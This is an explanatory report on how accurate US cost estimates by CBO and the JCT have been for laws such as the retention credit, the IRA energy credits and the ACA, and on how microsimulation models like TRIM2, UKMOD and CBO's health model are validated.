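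A related tax credit paid for sick and family leave. *The Budgetary Effects of the Tax Credit for Employer-Paid Sick and Family Leave* (Swagel, 2021) reports that CBO and the JCT expected it to cost $113 billion, but employers had claimed less than $7 billion by July 2021. Swagel pointed to generous unemployment benefits, which reduced the need for paid leave, and to a rule against claiming the credit for wages already covered by a forgiven loan. The gap of more than $100 billion may overstate the forecast's error, because the IRS had not yet counted claims by self-employed people and employers could still amend their returns. The forecast for the retention credit had also looked too high on the same day.

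### The energy credits of the Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created or extended tax credits for clean electricity, batteries, hydrogen, electric cars and other technologies. When it passed, the JCT estimated that the energy provisions would cost $271 billion from 2022 to 2031 (CRS, *Energy Tax Provisions*, 2024). Eighteen months later, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2024) raised the projected cost over 2024–2033 by $428 billion. By January 2025, Swagel put the total cost at $825 billion over 2025–2035 (Lawder, *US clean energy tax subsidies to cost $825 billion over 10 years*, Reuters, 2025).

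The $825 billion is three times the first estimate, but the two figures cover different years. Many of the credits start small and grow, so replacing early years with later ones raises the total even if nothing else changes. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *JCT Outlines Factors for IRA Clean Energy Revenue Estimates* (2023), the expected cost of the hydrogen credit rose to 2.5 times its former level, and nearly three-quarters of the increase came from adding 2032 and 2033. A fairer comparison stops in 2031, as the original estimate did. The Peterson Foundation's *These Tax Expenditures Cost Billions More Than Anticipated* gives $622 billion for 2024–2031, nearly 2.5 times the original estimate.

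Old data caused part of the error. Congress passed the law through reconciliation, a budget procedure whose rules bound the JCT to the 2021 baseline, so JCT staff used data and forecasts from 2020 and early 2021 for a vote in August 2022. They had assumed that Americans would buy 642,000 electric vehicles in 2031 without the law. The figure in the 2023 baseline was 2.3 million, though that baseline also counted plug-in hybrids and included the new credits. The JCT's main list of clean hydrogen projects had 16 entries in May 2021 and 114 two years later. Its staff argue that the 2021 data could not have justified forecasting so much growth in hydrogen. But CBO had published a newer economic forecast before the vote, and the JCT acknowledges that using it would have raised the estimate.

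Agency decisions caused another part of the increase. The Treasury decided that a car leased to a consumer can count as a commercial vehicle. This exempted leased cars from the limits on the buyer's income, the car's price and the origin of its parts, so dealers and customers leased more of them. The JCT had expected a narrower reading of the law. The Environmental Protection Agency then proposed stricter emissions standards, which would push manufacturers towards electric cars and so increase claims for the tax credits. CBO counted half of the effect, as it usually does for proposed rules. In *IRA Energy Provisions Cost Could Double With New Emissions Rule*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget put the full effect at about $280 billion through 2033. Half of that, about $140 billion, is roughly a third of CBO's $428 billion revision.

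It is debatable whether the emissions rule's effect on the cost should count as part of the JCT's error, because the JCT holds federal regulations constant when it scores a bill, just as CBO's baseline held tariffs constant before fiscal 2025. The $271 billion was a poor forecast of what the Treasury would pay, but a better estimate of what the law would have cost under the regulations of 2022.

The most striking miss was the cost estimate for electric car tax credits. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (NTUF), in *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO's Estimates*, compares an initial estimate of $14 billion for the clean vehicle credits with later estimates of about $200 billion from CBO and $400 billion from Penn Wharton. The Penn Wharton estimate may not be comparable with the others. The JCT warns that many outside analysts count the whole cost of a credit, while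 it counts only the change from the old law. Outside analysts also tend to leave out the extra tax that businesses pay on the income a credit generates, which makes their figures 20 to 25 percent larger.

All the later figures are forecasts too. In 2025 Congress repealed or phased out many of the credits, a change NTUF expects to save roughly $500 billion over a decade. The actual ten-year cost of the 2022 law as passed can therefore never be measured.

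### The 2017 tax law

The 2017 tax law cut the corporate tax rate permanently and reduced most people's income tax until the end of 2025. The JCT estimated that it would cost about $1.5 trillion over ten years. Its cost has no line of its own in the accounts, as a new credit's can, because the law changed the tax that nearly everyone was already paying. The cost is the difference between what the Treasury collected and what it would have collected under the old rules.

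Inflation makes this difference easy to misread. In an invented example, a government expects to collect $1,000 billion under the old law and $960 billion under the new one, so it forecasts that the tax cut will cost $40 billion. Prices then turn out 10 percent higher than forecast, and revenue is also 10 percent higher, at $1,056 billion. A supporter can truthfully say that the government collected more than the $1,000 billion it had expected without the cut. But without the cut it would have collected $1,100 billion. The cut therefore cost $44 billion, 10 percent more than forecast, because of inflation.

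A 10 percent surprise in the price level is realistic. Between 2021 and 2023, CBO raised its forecast of the price level at the end of 2031 by 9.6 percent, on the inflation measure that the JCT uses for the fuel credits.

The pandemic made the tax law's cost even harder to check. By CBO's estimate, laws passed after early March 2020 added $5.4 trillion to deficits from 2020 to 2022, more than three times what the tax law was forecast to cost in a decade. Households and businesses spent much of this money, which raised incomes and profits and therefore tax receipts. Changes in the economy and technical factors reduced deficits by $1.3 trillion over the same years. To find the tax law's effect in the revenue figures, an analyst has to remove all of these other effects first, and an error of a few percent in doing so would be as large as the tax law's effect.

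The last years of the JCT's forecast cannot be tested either, because it assumed that the individual tax cuts would lapse after 2025, and in July 2025 Congress extended most of them. Researchers can still compare companies whose taxes fell a lot with companies whose taxes hardly changed. This shows how companies responded, which is one of the inputs to the estimate. It does not show what total revenue would have been without the law, so any judgment of the $1.5 trillion estimate depends on a model of that revenue.

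### Why some estimates miss by so much

The largest overruns came from open-ended commitments, where the government pays everyone who qualifies and claims. The Inflation Reduction Act's credit for making batteries and parts for wind and solar power has no limit, and in 2023 the JCT named it as potentially the largest cost increase of all. The JCT could hardly underestimate the cost of the act's credit for investment in advanced energy projects, because Congress limited it to $10 billion. Congress also fixed the amounts for much of the Recovery Act's transport money, so CBO mainly had to forecast how fast agencies would spend it.

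A forecast for an open-ended programme can be wrong about the average payment or the number of claims. For drugs, CBO was wrong mainly about growth in spending, which depends heavily on prices. For the retention credit, the JCT was wrong mainly about the number of claims and when they would arrive. A jump in claims can be hard to explain even in an old programme. Refunds and credits for gasoline exempt from fuel tax, such as fuel farmers use off the road, averaged about $1 billion a year for a decade and then reached an estimated $18 billion in 2023. CBO, the JCT and the Treasury discussed the increase but could not identify a cause. The IRS later held back many of the claims and audited them.

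Some disagreements about what a law means are visible before it passes. A 2019 bill would have clarified who was responsible for the medical care of Native Americans in certain jails. The Indian Health Service thought the bill could require it to provide significantly more care. CBO thought the bill settled a point of confusion and estimated no significant cost. Legislators can't see from a single estimate that it depends on a choice between readings. An estimate for each reading would have shown them which words to clarify.

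### Critics' lists and the selection problem

Eight entries on FGA's list of CBO's ten worst blunders of this century are about particular policies, and in seven of them CBO underestimated spending or participation. The exception is enrolment in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, which CBO overestimated. FGA left out Medicare Part D, although CBO overestimated its cost by $194 billion.

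The list also mixes real misses with weaker examples. FGA is right about food stamps in the Recovery Act, as CBO's own review confirms. For the child tax credit, however, it compares a $109 billion score for the 2021 expansion with a $185 billion score for a later proposal to extend it. The scores are for different policies, so the gap between them is not an error in either. Better evidence is CBO's admission that it underestimated spending on the credit in fiscal 2022 by $34 billion. FGA also blames CBO for the energy credit estimates, which the JCT produced.

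Dublois (2025), in testimony to Congress, gave an example of overestimated revenue. Congress had provided nearly $80 billion for tax enforcement, and CBO expected it to bring in nearly $7.2 billion by the end of fiscal 2024, but the IRS announced $1.3 billion. Congress later cut the funding to $57.8 billion, so part of the gap was not due to CBO's forecasting. The IRS also counted money that it attributed to the new effort, which may not equal the revenue that the funding added.

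A study from the Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that supports health policy research, found errors in the opposite direction. It concluded that CBO had substantially underestimated the savings from all three major Medicare reforms it examined, from the 1980s, the 1990s and 2003. CBO wants strong evidence that a measure has saved money in the past, which new measures lack, and it struggles to estimate the combined effect of changes that interact. The study compared actual with predicted spending, so it probably credits the reforms with some savings that would have happened without them. Growth in drug spending, for example, slowed before Part D began.

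Both kinds of list are selective. FGA says that CBO produces 600 to 800 cost estimates a year, so the ten on FGA's list come from a period with well over ten thousand. Nobody has checked most of the others, so they may be inaccurate too, but a list of the worst cases cannot show how common such cases are. Elmendorf's list cannot show this either, because he chose laws whose costs analysts could trace. These were often new programmes, which are harder to forecast than small changes to old ones.

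Congress's choice of which bills to pass should push the record of enacted laws towards underestimates, even if the estimators have no bias. Suppose that ten bills would each cost $100 billion, and that CBO scores five of them at $80 billion and five at $120 billion. Its errors average zero. If Congress passes only the five that look cheaper, each new law will cost $20 billion more than its score, and a check of the enacted laws will find only underestimates. Members of Congress also vote for other reasons, and the effect can't be measured directly because rejected bills have no actual costs to compare with their scores.

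An estimate of a credit's cost can also be too low by more than it can be too high. A credit cannot cost less than nothing, so the $113 billion estimate for paid leave could be at most $113 billion too high. Underestimates have no such limit, and the retention credit cost $224 billion more than estimated. Lists of the largest misses in dollars will therefore tend to contain more underestimates than overestimates.

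Swagel answered CBO's critics in his 2021 letters, writing that such differences are not unusual and that CBO regularly reviews the reasons for them. CBO does not class later changes in a law's expected cost as legislative. It counts the $428 billion increase for the energy credits, for example, as technical. This is reasonable for keeping the baseline up to date, but anyone who adds up the legislative changes in CBO's published tables will get the original scores without the later corrections.

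### Proposals for mandatory review

In 2025, Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the CBO Scoring Accountability Act, which would require CBO to publish follow-up analyses of major laws. If a law's actual effect differed from the estimate by more than 10 percent, CBO would have to notify Congress and explain why. Federal agencies would have to supply the data. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

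NTUF supports the bill and notes that CBO's regular reports do not always examine specific laws. CBO has voluntarily reviewed some laws, including the food stamp provisions of the Recovery Act, but it chooses which ones. A fixed rule would remove that choice and so reduce the selection problem, at least among laws that pass.

A 10 percent threshold would have flagged three of the five cases in Elmendorf's table: the drug benefit and both auction laws. It would not have flagged the Recovery Act, because the law's total cost was within 7 percent of the estimate, although its food stamp provisions cost more than twice their estimate. Reviewers would need to test each of a law's main provisions separately.

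They would also need a date for the test. A review of the retention credit in mid-2021 would have found that the cost forecast was much too high, and a review in 2023 would have found that it was much too low. For laws that amend existing programmes, CBO would still have to estimate what would have happened without the new law. A review of the 2017 tax law would produce a new estimate, made with better data but the same kind of model.

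## The TRIM2 experiment and later tests of microsimulation models

A new estimate from the same kind of model helps only if the model is reasonably good, and few researchers have checked whether these models are. The most instructive early test is in *Validation* (1991), a chapter of the National Research Council's review of US policy models. The review panel worked with the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, to test TRIM2 (Transfer Income Model 2), which federal officials used to estimate the cost of changes to welfare programmes. The panel wanted to know how well TRIM2 would have forecast Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main US cash welfare programme for poor families, and how much the forecast depended on choices that the model's builders could reasonably have made differently.

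### Sixteen versions of one model

The panel took 1983 survey data on household incomes, applied the 1987 AFDC rules and compared the results with that year's administrative records. It supplied the actual 1987 population and unemployment figures where the model needed them, so a bad economic forecast could not cause any of the error. The panel then replaced parts of the model with plausible alternatives.

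- The survey misses some kinds of people more than others, and TRIM2 made no correction for this. The alternative gave more weight to the kinds of household that the survey tends to miss.
- The survey records earnings for a whole year, but AFDC assessed families month by month. TRIM2 had a detailed module for spreading work and earnings over the months. The alternative was an older, simpler one that gave each person at most one spell in work and one out of work.
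- The 1983 data were four years old by 1987. The panel tried leaving them alone, and it tried reweighting the households to match the 1987 population by age, sex and race. In a third version it also adjusted employment to match 1987 unemployment, and in a fourth it raised incomes as well.

The three modelling choices, with two, two and four options, give 16 versions of TRIM2. All 16 started from the same surveyed households, so their results differ only because of these choices. The table shows some of the forecast changes from 1983 to 1987.

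| Change, 1983 to 1987 | Recorded | Lowest version | Highest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFDC caseload | +98,000 | −213,000 | +293,000 |
| Total benefits | +$2.5 billion | +$1.6 billion | +$3.7 billion |
| Cases with no adult earnings, percentage points | −2.3 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| Cases with a black non-Hispanic head, percentage points | −2.8 | −1.9 | 0.0 |

Some versions forecast a rise in the caseload and others a fall. All of them forecast higher spending, but their estimates of the increase ranged from 37 percent too low to 50 percent too high.

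These errors look much smaller as a share of the whole programme. The 1983 caseload was about 3.6 million. If every version had started from that figure, the forecasts for 1987 would have been between 8 percent too low and 5 percent too high, which is respectable for a four-year forecast. But the caseload grew by only 98,000 over those four years. The largest underestimate was about three times that growth, and the largest overestimate was about twice it.

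### No version was clearly best

*A Validation Experiment with TRIM2* (Cohen, Billard and colleagues, 1991) ranked the 16 versions, along with a naive forecast that nothing would change after 1983, on 13 outcomes. No version did well on every outcome. The standard TRIM2 had the best average rank for forecasts of change, which suggests that its builders had chosen sensibly, but a version with the older monthly module ranked best for levels.

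The naive forecast had a better average rank for change than nine of the 16 versions of TRIM2, and on the caseload alone it beat 11. Cohen and colleagues considered this an unfair test, because the AFDC rules had changed little while unemployment had fallen from 8 to 5 percent. They wrote that any version unable to beat the naive forecast after a big reform would be seriously flawed. TRIM2 was also far better at some things, such as matching the recorded spread of benefit amounts. On a measure of error in that spread, the worst version of TRIM2 scored 127 and the naive forecast scored 2,015.

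Updating the data more thoroughly did not help. Within each group of four versions that differed only in updating, the one that adjusted population, unemployment and incomes ranked worst on average at simulating change. Newer data did not always help either. Simulations of the 1987 rules on 1983 data were sometimes more accurate than simulations on the survey that covered 1987. The Urban Institute investigated and found that the newer survey contained too few eligible families in eight states. In New Mexico, the simulated number of eligible families had dropped by 32 percent in a year.

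The panel warned against treating the spread of the 16 versions as a prediction interval. For three of the ten family characteristics in its comparison, including the two in the table, the recorded change lay outside the range of all 16 versions. The panel also left out what may be the most important module, the one for take-up. *A Validation Experiment with TRIM2* reports that the team considered varying the take-up formula but did not have time. Richard Michel of the Urban Institute had called the take-up adjustments "really the core of the model's credibility".

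The design may have widened the range slightly. The team measured every change from a 1983 baseline that used the detailed monthly module, even for the eight versions that used the older one. For those eight, part of the forecast change from 1983 to 1987 comes from the change of method. This probably explains little of the spread, because the panel found that the choice of monthly module made much less difference than the other two choices.

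### Why sampling error misses this

The margin of error for a survey-based estimate usually refers to sampling error, which arises because the survey happened to reach some households and not others. Analysts can estimate it for a microsimulation model with the bootstrap. They draw many new samples at random from the surveyed households, allowing the same household to appear more than once, run the model on each sample and see how much the results vary.

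Those runs all use the same monthly module, updating method and take-up formula. An error in any of these affects every run, so the results can cluster tightly around the wrong number. Suppose a bootstrap gave each caseload forecast a margin of 50,000 either side (an invented figure). The lowest version of TRIM2 would then have forecast a fall of between 163,000 and 263,000, and the highest a rise of between 243,000 and 343,000. Both ranges would exclude the true rise of 98,000. A survey ten times larger would narrow the ranges but would not bring them closer to the true figure.

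The National Research Council thought that sampling error in the main survey might well be the smallest source of error in these models. It couldn't confirm this, because the experiment did not estimate the sampling error of any version. Even so, an office that publishes only a sampling margin of error leaves out a kind of error that was big enough in this experiment to change the sign of the forecast.

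### Earlier tests

The panel found only 13 earlier validation studies, although policy analysts had used microsimulation for more than 20 years and built at least six major models. Nine of the 13 compared a model's output with outside evidence, and only one clearly did so more than once.

In that 1988 study, Kormendi and Meguire used TRIM2 to simulate how welfare changed between 1979 and 1985 and compared the results with survey data. The errors were generally 5 to 30 percent for the number of households receiving welfare and 1 to 6 percent for total benefits. More worryingly, the National Research Council's *Evaluations of Microsimulation Models* (1991) reports that in the same study the forecast numbers of households were essentially uncorrelated with the survey's across the states, both for 1979 to 1985 and for 1983 to 1985.

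The panel was surprised that TRIM2 was more accurate on total benefits than on the number of households, because the Urban Institute routinely adjusted the model to match recorded numbers of households, not recorded spending. If the total is nearly right but the number of households is wrong, an error in the average payment must be offsetting the difference, and a reform that changed who qualifies could expose both errors. The benchmark was also a survey with errors of its own, so some of the mismatch may not come from TRIM2.

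In 1989, Doyle and Trippe tested a food stamp model called MATH against records for August 1984. It estimated total cost and caseload well, but it produced too many households with elderly members and too few that received welfare and had school-age children. They also checked whether updating a 1980 file to 1984 made the estimates more accurate. It did for the characteristics that the analysts had used as targets, but estimates of others, including income relative to the poverty line, stayed the same or got slightly worse. This is consistent with the TRIM2 experiment, in which full updating performed poorly.

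Long-range models can diverge much further. In 1984 Haveman and Lacker compared two US pension models, DYNASIM and PRISM, on the average private pension that 65-year-old men would receive in 2000. DYNASIM projected $3,509 and PRISM projected $6,160, which is 76 percent more. The models had different starting samples, equations and assumptions. The teams used different price or wage series to raise fixed dollar amounts over time, and this seemingly minor difference alone made PRISM's estimate of spending by one type of pension plan nearly 50 percent higher. Haveman and Lacker had no budget to swap parts between the models, and they could not say which projection was more reliable.

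Different models can also produce the same wrong figure. For years the main welfare models all put take-up of AFDC above 90 percent, and analysts believed that nearly every eligible family was already claiming. Then the simulated rate fell to about 80 percent, mainly because the Census Bureau made a small change in how it coded family relationships. The change revealed about a million eligible families, many of whom were not claiming. Analysts had checked their results against each other's, but they had all relied on the same survey.

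### Are differences safer than levels?

The panel did not test its argument that differences between policies are safer to estimate than levels because shared errors cancel out. A test would have required running all 16 versions under two sets of rules for the same year and checking whether they disagreed less about the difference than about the levels. The panel wrote that it would have liked to do this with a national minimum benefit but lacked the time and money.

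For sampling error, there is now good evidence that the panel was right. Goedemé, Van den Bosch and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Statistical Significance of Microsimulation Results*, simulated the abolition of family benefits in Lithuania. Average income was €1,520 before the reform and €1,493 after it. Each average had a standard error (a measure of typical sampling error) of about €24, so the loss of €26 might seem too small to detect. But both averages come from the same households. A sample that happens to include too many rich people raises both. The formula takes this into account through the covariance, which measures how far two estimates move together:

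variance of the difference = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance

With a single sample, the variance of the difference is 596.3 + 593.4 − 2 × 594.5, or about 0.7, so the standard error is a little under €1 and the 95 percent confidence interval for the loss is €25 to €28. Two separate samples would have a covariance of zero and a standard error of about €34, more than the effect itself.

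The gain is smaller for some other measures. When the poverty line depended on median income in the sample, abolishing the benefits raised the poverty rate by 0.5 percentage points, with an interval that just reached zero. Goedemé and colleagues also did not account for errors in the simulation. They noted that a mistake affecting the results both before and after a reform can make the calculated margin of error too narrow and the difference itself wrong.

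TRIM2 produced an error of this kind while Congress was debating welfare reform in the 1980s. One proposal required all states to offer AFDC to two-parent families with an unemployed parent, which some states already did by choice. The take-up formula used the existence of such a programme as an indicator that a state was generous, and generous states had higher take-up. So when analysts simulated the programme in every state, TRIM2 also raised take-up among single-parent families, whom the proposal did not affect. The error was visible only when the simulated reform was compared with the baseline. Analysts at CBO noticed it because their own model did not produce the same result.

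The panel's argument therefore holds for sampling error, and it should hold for any mistake that a reform doesn't affect, such as an income source missing from both runs. It fails when the reform changes something the model gets wrong. Take-up is an obvious risk because many reforms are meant to change it.

### Checking totals today

Validation against official totals has since become routine in Europe. EUROMOD, a tax and benefit model for the countries of the EU, has national teams that compare its results with official statistics. Finland's team, for example, does this every year (Pyy-Martikainen, Räsänen and Simanainen, 2026, *EUROMOD Country Report*). EUROMOD's modelling rules require simulated totals to match official ones as closely as possible, but forbid adjustments that would distort the effect of a simulated change. The ban is sensible because modellers can always match a total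 by scaling the results, but the scaling may then carry over into every reform they simulate.

EUROMOD's standard assumptions are that everyone claims the benefits they are entitled to and nobody evades tax, which can make simulated poverty lower than measured poverty. They would also tend to make the estimated cost of a more generous means-tested benefit too high.

UKMOD, a sister model for the UK, corrects for incomplete take-up. Its latest validation is in *UKMOD Country Report 2023-2030* (van de Ven and Popova, 2026). The table gives some of the results for the financial year 2023–24, in billions of pounds.

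| Tax or benefit | UKMOD | Official | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | 52.5 | 52.1 | +1% |
| Child Benefit | 12.1 | 12.1 | 0% |
| Pension Credit | 5.4 | 5.5 | −2% |
| Income tax | 260.6 | 297.5 | −12% |
| Housing Benefit | 10.0 | 15.8 | −37% |
| Employment and Support Allowance (means-tested) | 3.6 | 7.4 | −51% |
| Income Support and means-tested Jobseeker's Allowance | 2.4 | 0.6 | +277% |

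The model is very accurate for the largest benefit and poor for several older ones that Universal Credit is replacing. The last two rows are connected because which of the two benefits people receive depends on whether they are fit for work. UKMOD has to estimate this from other information in the survey, and it seems to class too many people as fit. Combining the two rows reduces the error to 25 percent. The Housing Benefit shortfall comes from the survey data, in which people reported receiving only £10.1 billion.

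Some of the weaknesses are getting worse. Fewer households now answer the survey, and the take-up rates in UKMOD date from 2021 or earlier, except those for Scotland and people over pension age. Van de Ven and Popova call these rates an increasingly tenuous basis for projections and say they have found no remedy. The model also assumes that the population stays as it was in 2023–24. It does not simulate the main disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment, but takes the recipients from the survey and raises their payments over time. This gives spending of £23.0 billion for 2029. The official forecast is £41.4 billion because it allows for many more claimants. UKMOD's developers do not present this figure as a forecast of total spending, but someone who had seen only the close match for Universal Credit could easily use it as one.

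Comparisons like these are a weaker test when the model was calibrated to the figures it is compared with. PolicyEngine, an open-source model, compares its UK totals with official figures and with UKMOD's totals. The official figures in its code come from the model's own calibration parameters, so a close match to them would mainly show that the calibration had worked.

### Testing a predicted change

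A model that matches this year's totals may still fail to predict what a reform will do, as Figari and colleagues noted in 2014. They added that independent estimates of a reform's effect are usually unavailable. Van de Ven and Popova are more hopeful, arguing that UKMOD is a decent basis for comparing a reform with the baseline because it reproduces the distribution of tax payments well. Their argument is plausible for a change in tax rates, but it relies on the same reasoning about differences as the panel's, and their report does not test it against a reform.

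The TRIM2 experiment mostly showed how well the model followed a changing economy, because AFDC rules barely changed between 1983 and 1987. It was therefore also a weak test of how well the model forecasts the effects of policy changes. Kormendi and Meguire came closer to testing that, because their longer period included large welfare cuts in 1981.

More recent tests concern one part of the problem, how many hours people work. In 1989 Burtless complained that nobody had tested these models' behavioural predictions against events outside the period used to build them. Economists have since done something close to this. In *Analysing Tax-Benefit Reforms in the Netherlands*, Egbert Jongen of the CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, and his co-author estimated how people trade income against free time, then used the resulting model to simulate past Dutch reforms. The model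 predicted well how the reforms had changed people's work, which other studies had measured against comparison groups. In 2015 Hansen and Liu, and separately Thoresen and Vattø, published similar tests of labour supply models.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can predict the effect of a policy, but the researchers made their predictions after the reforms, when the results were already known. The benchmarks are also estimates. The tests cover how working hours responded, not take-up or total cost, which were larger sources of error in the US cases in the previous section.

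A full test would need a forecast of a specific law's effect, made before the law passed, and a credible estimate of what would have happened without it. Few such tests have been published. Governments often pass a different version of a law from the one analysts simulated, so someone has to rerun the old model with the rules that passed, which is possible only if the old data and program still exist. Cost is another obstacle. The TRIM2 experiment took about 1,400 hours of staff time and cost roughly $60,000, not counting computers or the panel's own time on the analysis. The panel recommended that agencies set aside part of their modelling budgets for validation, suggesting 10 to 15 percent, and pay a separate organisation to carry out the deeper studies. CBO's health insurance model is one of the few that have faced something like a full test, because Congress passed a very large reform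 in 2010 and officials then counted who enrolled.

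## Health insurance forecasts in 2010 and 2026

The reform was the Affordable Care Act (ACA), whose main provisions took effect in 2014. It opened Medicaid to adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the federal poverty level. It also created marketplaces where people without an affordable offer from an employer or a public programme can buy private insurance. Customers with incomes between 100 and 400 percent of the poverty level generally get a tax credit:

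tax credit = premium of a benchmark plan − a set percentage of household income

The law's individual mandate penalised people who went without insurance. In 2014 the penalty was the greater of $95 and 1 percent of income above a threshold, and by 2016 it had risen to the greater of $695 and 2.5 percent.

### How CBO's model works

To estimate the law's cost, CBO had to forecast where people would get insurance as well as how many would have it, because the government spends very different amounts on someone on Medicaid and someone in an employer's plan. It used its Health Insurance Simulation Model, a microsimulation model that dates from about 2004.

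In the version that CBO (2009) presented a year before the vote, analysts began with a survey that recorded each person's insurance. They grouped workers into synthetic firms, which are made-up workforces, because employers decide whether to offer insurance. People and firms then responded to changes in price:

coverage next year = f(coverage this year, percentage change in price × elasticity, other characteristics)

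An elasticity is the percentage change in demand when the price rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of −0.3, a subsidy that cut the price by 40 percent would raise the number of buyers by 12 percent. CBO's *Taxes and Health Insurance* (2008) explains that the elasticities came from published research. Those studies provided little evidence about a national market that combined subsidies with a penalty, because no such market existed.

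Analysts still relied on elasticities in 2014, as Banthin (2014) explained in *Microsimulation of Demand for Health Insurance*. For its spring 2019 baseline, CBO replaced the model with HISIM2, which uses new data and a different account of how people choose. Banthin and Minicozzi (2018) describe it in *How CBO Is Updating Its Health Insurance Simulation Model*. The survey data now come from years after the ACA took effect. Each person has a range of possible medical spending, with a probability for each amount, and each individual or family compares all the options open to it. A simplified version of the comparison is

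score = income − premium − expected medical bills − k × variance of the bills

where the variance measures how unpredictable the bills are and k is how much the person dislikes that risk. Take someone who earns $30,000 and has a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 medical bill and otherwise no bills. With an invented k of 0.0001, going uninsured scores 30,000 − 1,000 − 900 = 28,100. A plan that costs $1,500 after the subsidy and limits the bill to $3,000 scores 30,000 − 1,500 − 300 − 81 = 28,119. The person buys the plan, but would drop it if the premium rose by $20.

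In CBO's model, employers choose before households do, and new tax records give CBO better data on who works together. The model bases premiums on the expected spending of the people who enrol. If healthy people leave, premiums rise, which can drive out more of them.

CBO sets many of the model's parameters to reproduce the coverage people had in the base year, so matching that year's coverage doesn't test the model. The 2010 forecasts tested the old version, and the end of the enhanced subsidies in 2026 tests the new one.

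### CBO's review of its own forecasts

*CBO's Record of Projecting Subsidies for Health Insurance Under the Affordable Care Act* reviews two sets of CBO forecasts, one from March 2010, when the law passed, and one from May 2013, a few months before the marketplaces opened. It covers spending that the accounts show separately, mainly Medicaid for newly eligible people and marketplace subsidies.

| Forecast made in | Subsidies, 2014 and 2015 combined | Subsidies, 2016 | Share of people under 65 with insurance, 2016 |
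|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 14% too high | 43% too high | 92% |
| May 2013 | 14% too low | 29% too high | 89% |
| Outcome | | | 90% |

The newer forecast was no more accurate for 2014 and 2015, though it was made three years later and after a major court ruling. Both forecasts were much too high for 2016. CBO had expected marketplace enrolment to grow from 8 million in 2014 to 13 million in 2015 and 21 million in 2016. According to *Choose Your Own Adventure*, from the enrolment-tracking website ACA Signups, average monthly enrolment was only about 10 million from 2016 to 2020.

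The coverage forecasts look very accurate partly because most people already had insurance. Before the main provisions took effect, 83 percent were insured in 2013. In 2010, CBO forecast that 8 percent would be uninsured in 2016. The actual share was 10 percent, so the forecast was a fifth too low.

The review could not test CBO's estimate that the law as a whole would reduce the deficit, the most politically important number of 2010, because the law's Medicare savings and many of its new taxes have no separate line in the accounts. Even the Medicaid figures are incomplete. The publicity and the mandate led some people who had long been eligible to sign up, and nobody can distinguish them from those who would have enrolled anyway.

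### A good total with large errors inside it

*The CBO's Crystal Ball* (Glied, Arora and Solis-Roman, 2015) found that CBO had overestimated marketplace enrolment by 30 percent and marketplace costs by 28 percent, and had underestimated Medicaid enrolment by about 14 percent. These results predate the much larger marketplace error of 2016. The two enrolment errors offset each other in the total number of insured people, much as the errors in the number of families and in take-up did in the earlier example of an invented benefit.

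A second cause was employers' behaviour. CBO expected several million people to move to the marketplaces because their employers would stop offering insurance. This did not happen, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that defends the law. A worker who stays in an employer's plan instead of moving to a marketplace reduces marketplace enrolment but not the number of insured people, so CBO could be wrong about millions of workers without making its coverage forecast less accurate.

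CBO had warned that its estimate of employers' decisions was especially uncertain. In 2012 it published an analysis showing that total coverage and the law's total cost would be similar whether many or few firms dropped insurance, although marketplace enrolment would be very different. One reason the cost would be similar is that employer insurance is tax-free, so when a firm drops it and pays higher wages instead, the extra tax revenue offsets some of the cost of subsidies.

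Whether these errors mattered depends on who was using the forecast. It gave members of Congress a good estimate of how many people would gain insurance, but an insurer that used the 2010 figure to plan for the 2016 marketplaces would have expected twice as many customers as enrolled.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

In 2012 the Supreme Court made the Medicaid expansion optional for states, and 19 of them had still not adopted it by 2017. This makes the 2010 forecast harder to judge, because CBO had estimated the cost of a law that required every state to expand.

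The ruling can't explain the marketplace error, however. In states that did not expand Medicaid, people with incomes between 100 and 138 percent of the poverty level became eligible for marketplace subsidies instead. CBO therefore raised its 2016 marketplace forecast from 21 to 23 million after the ruling, which made the error larger.

The ruling did affect the number of uninsured people. CBO forecast in 2010 that 7.6 percent of people under 65 would be uninsured in 2016, but 10.4 percent were. The rate had fallen from over 18 percent in 2010, about three-quarters of the predicted drop. CBPP adjusted the forecast for the states that did not expand Medicaid, using the Urban Institute's estimate that 4 to 5 million more people would be insured if they had. The adjusted forecast is 9.4 percent, and the actual drop was almost 90 percent of the drop it predicts. A fact-check carried by WBIR, a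 Tennessee television station, instead used CBO's 2012 forecast of 11 percent, which was slightly too pessimistic.

The adjusted forecast is the fairer test of the model, though the adjustment is an estimate. CBO attributes less of its subsidy error to court rulings, later laws and administrative decisions than to the economy and people's responses to the law.

### Other forecasters

Like CBO, other organisations overestimated marketplace enrolment. Blase (2015) collected the forecasts made in 2010 in *Downgrading the Affordable Care Act*, and the table shows them in millions of enrolees. The Medicare actuary works for the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, and RAND is a private research organisation.

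| Forecaster | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 8.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Medicare actuary | 16.9 | 18.6 | 24.8 |
| RAND | 16.0 | 24.0 | 27.0 |

CBO did better mainly because it expected a slow start. Its estimates of total subsidies for 2014 and 2015 were much closer to the outcome than those of RAND, the actuary and the Lewin Group, a consulting firm. But for 2016, its estimate was about the same as the average of the other three, and the four estimates were too high on average.

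CBO had to estimate part of the outcome itself for this comparison, because the other forecasts covered a broader category of spending, including spending on people who were already eligible for Medicaid. That part was about 10 percent of the total in 2016, too little to change the ranking much. More importantly, every forecaster in the table expected at least twice as many marketplace customers in 2016 as there were, so agreement among the models would have given false reassurance, as it had with the take-up of cash welfare.

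### The critics' case

Blase argues that the models were most wrong about people who earned too much for large subsidies. Deductibles were high, and a healthy person could often do better by going uninsured and paying the penalty. The customers who enrolled were older and sicker than insurers had expected. In 2014 insurers' losses on these plans were about 12 percent of premiums, despite $8 billion in government help with the most expensive customers.

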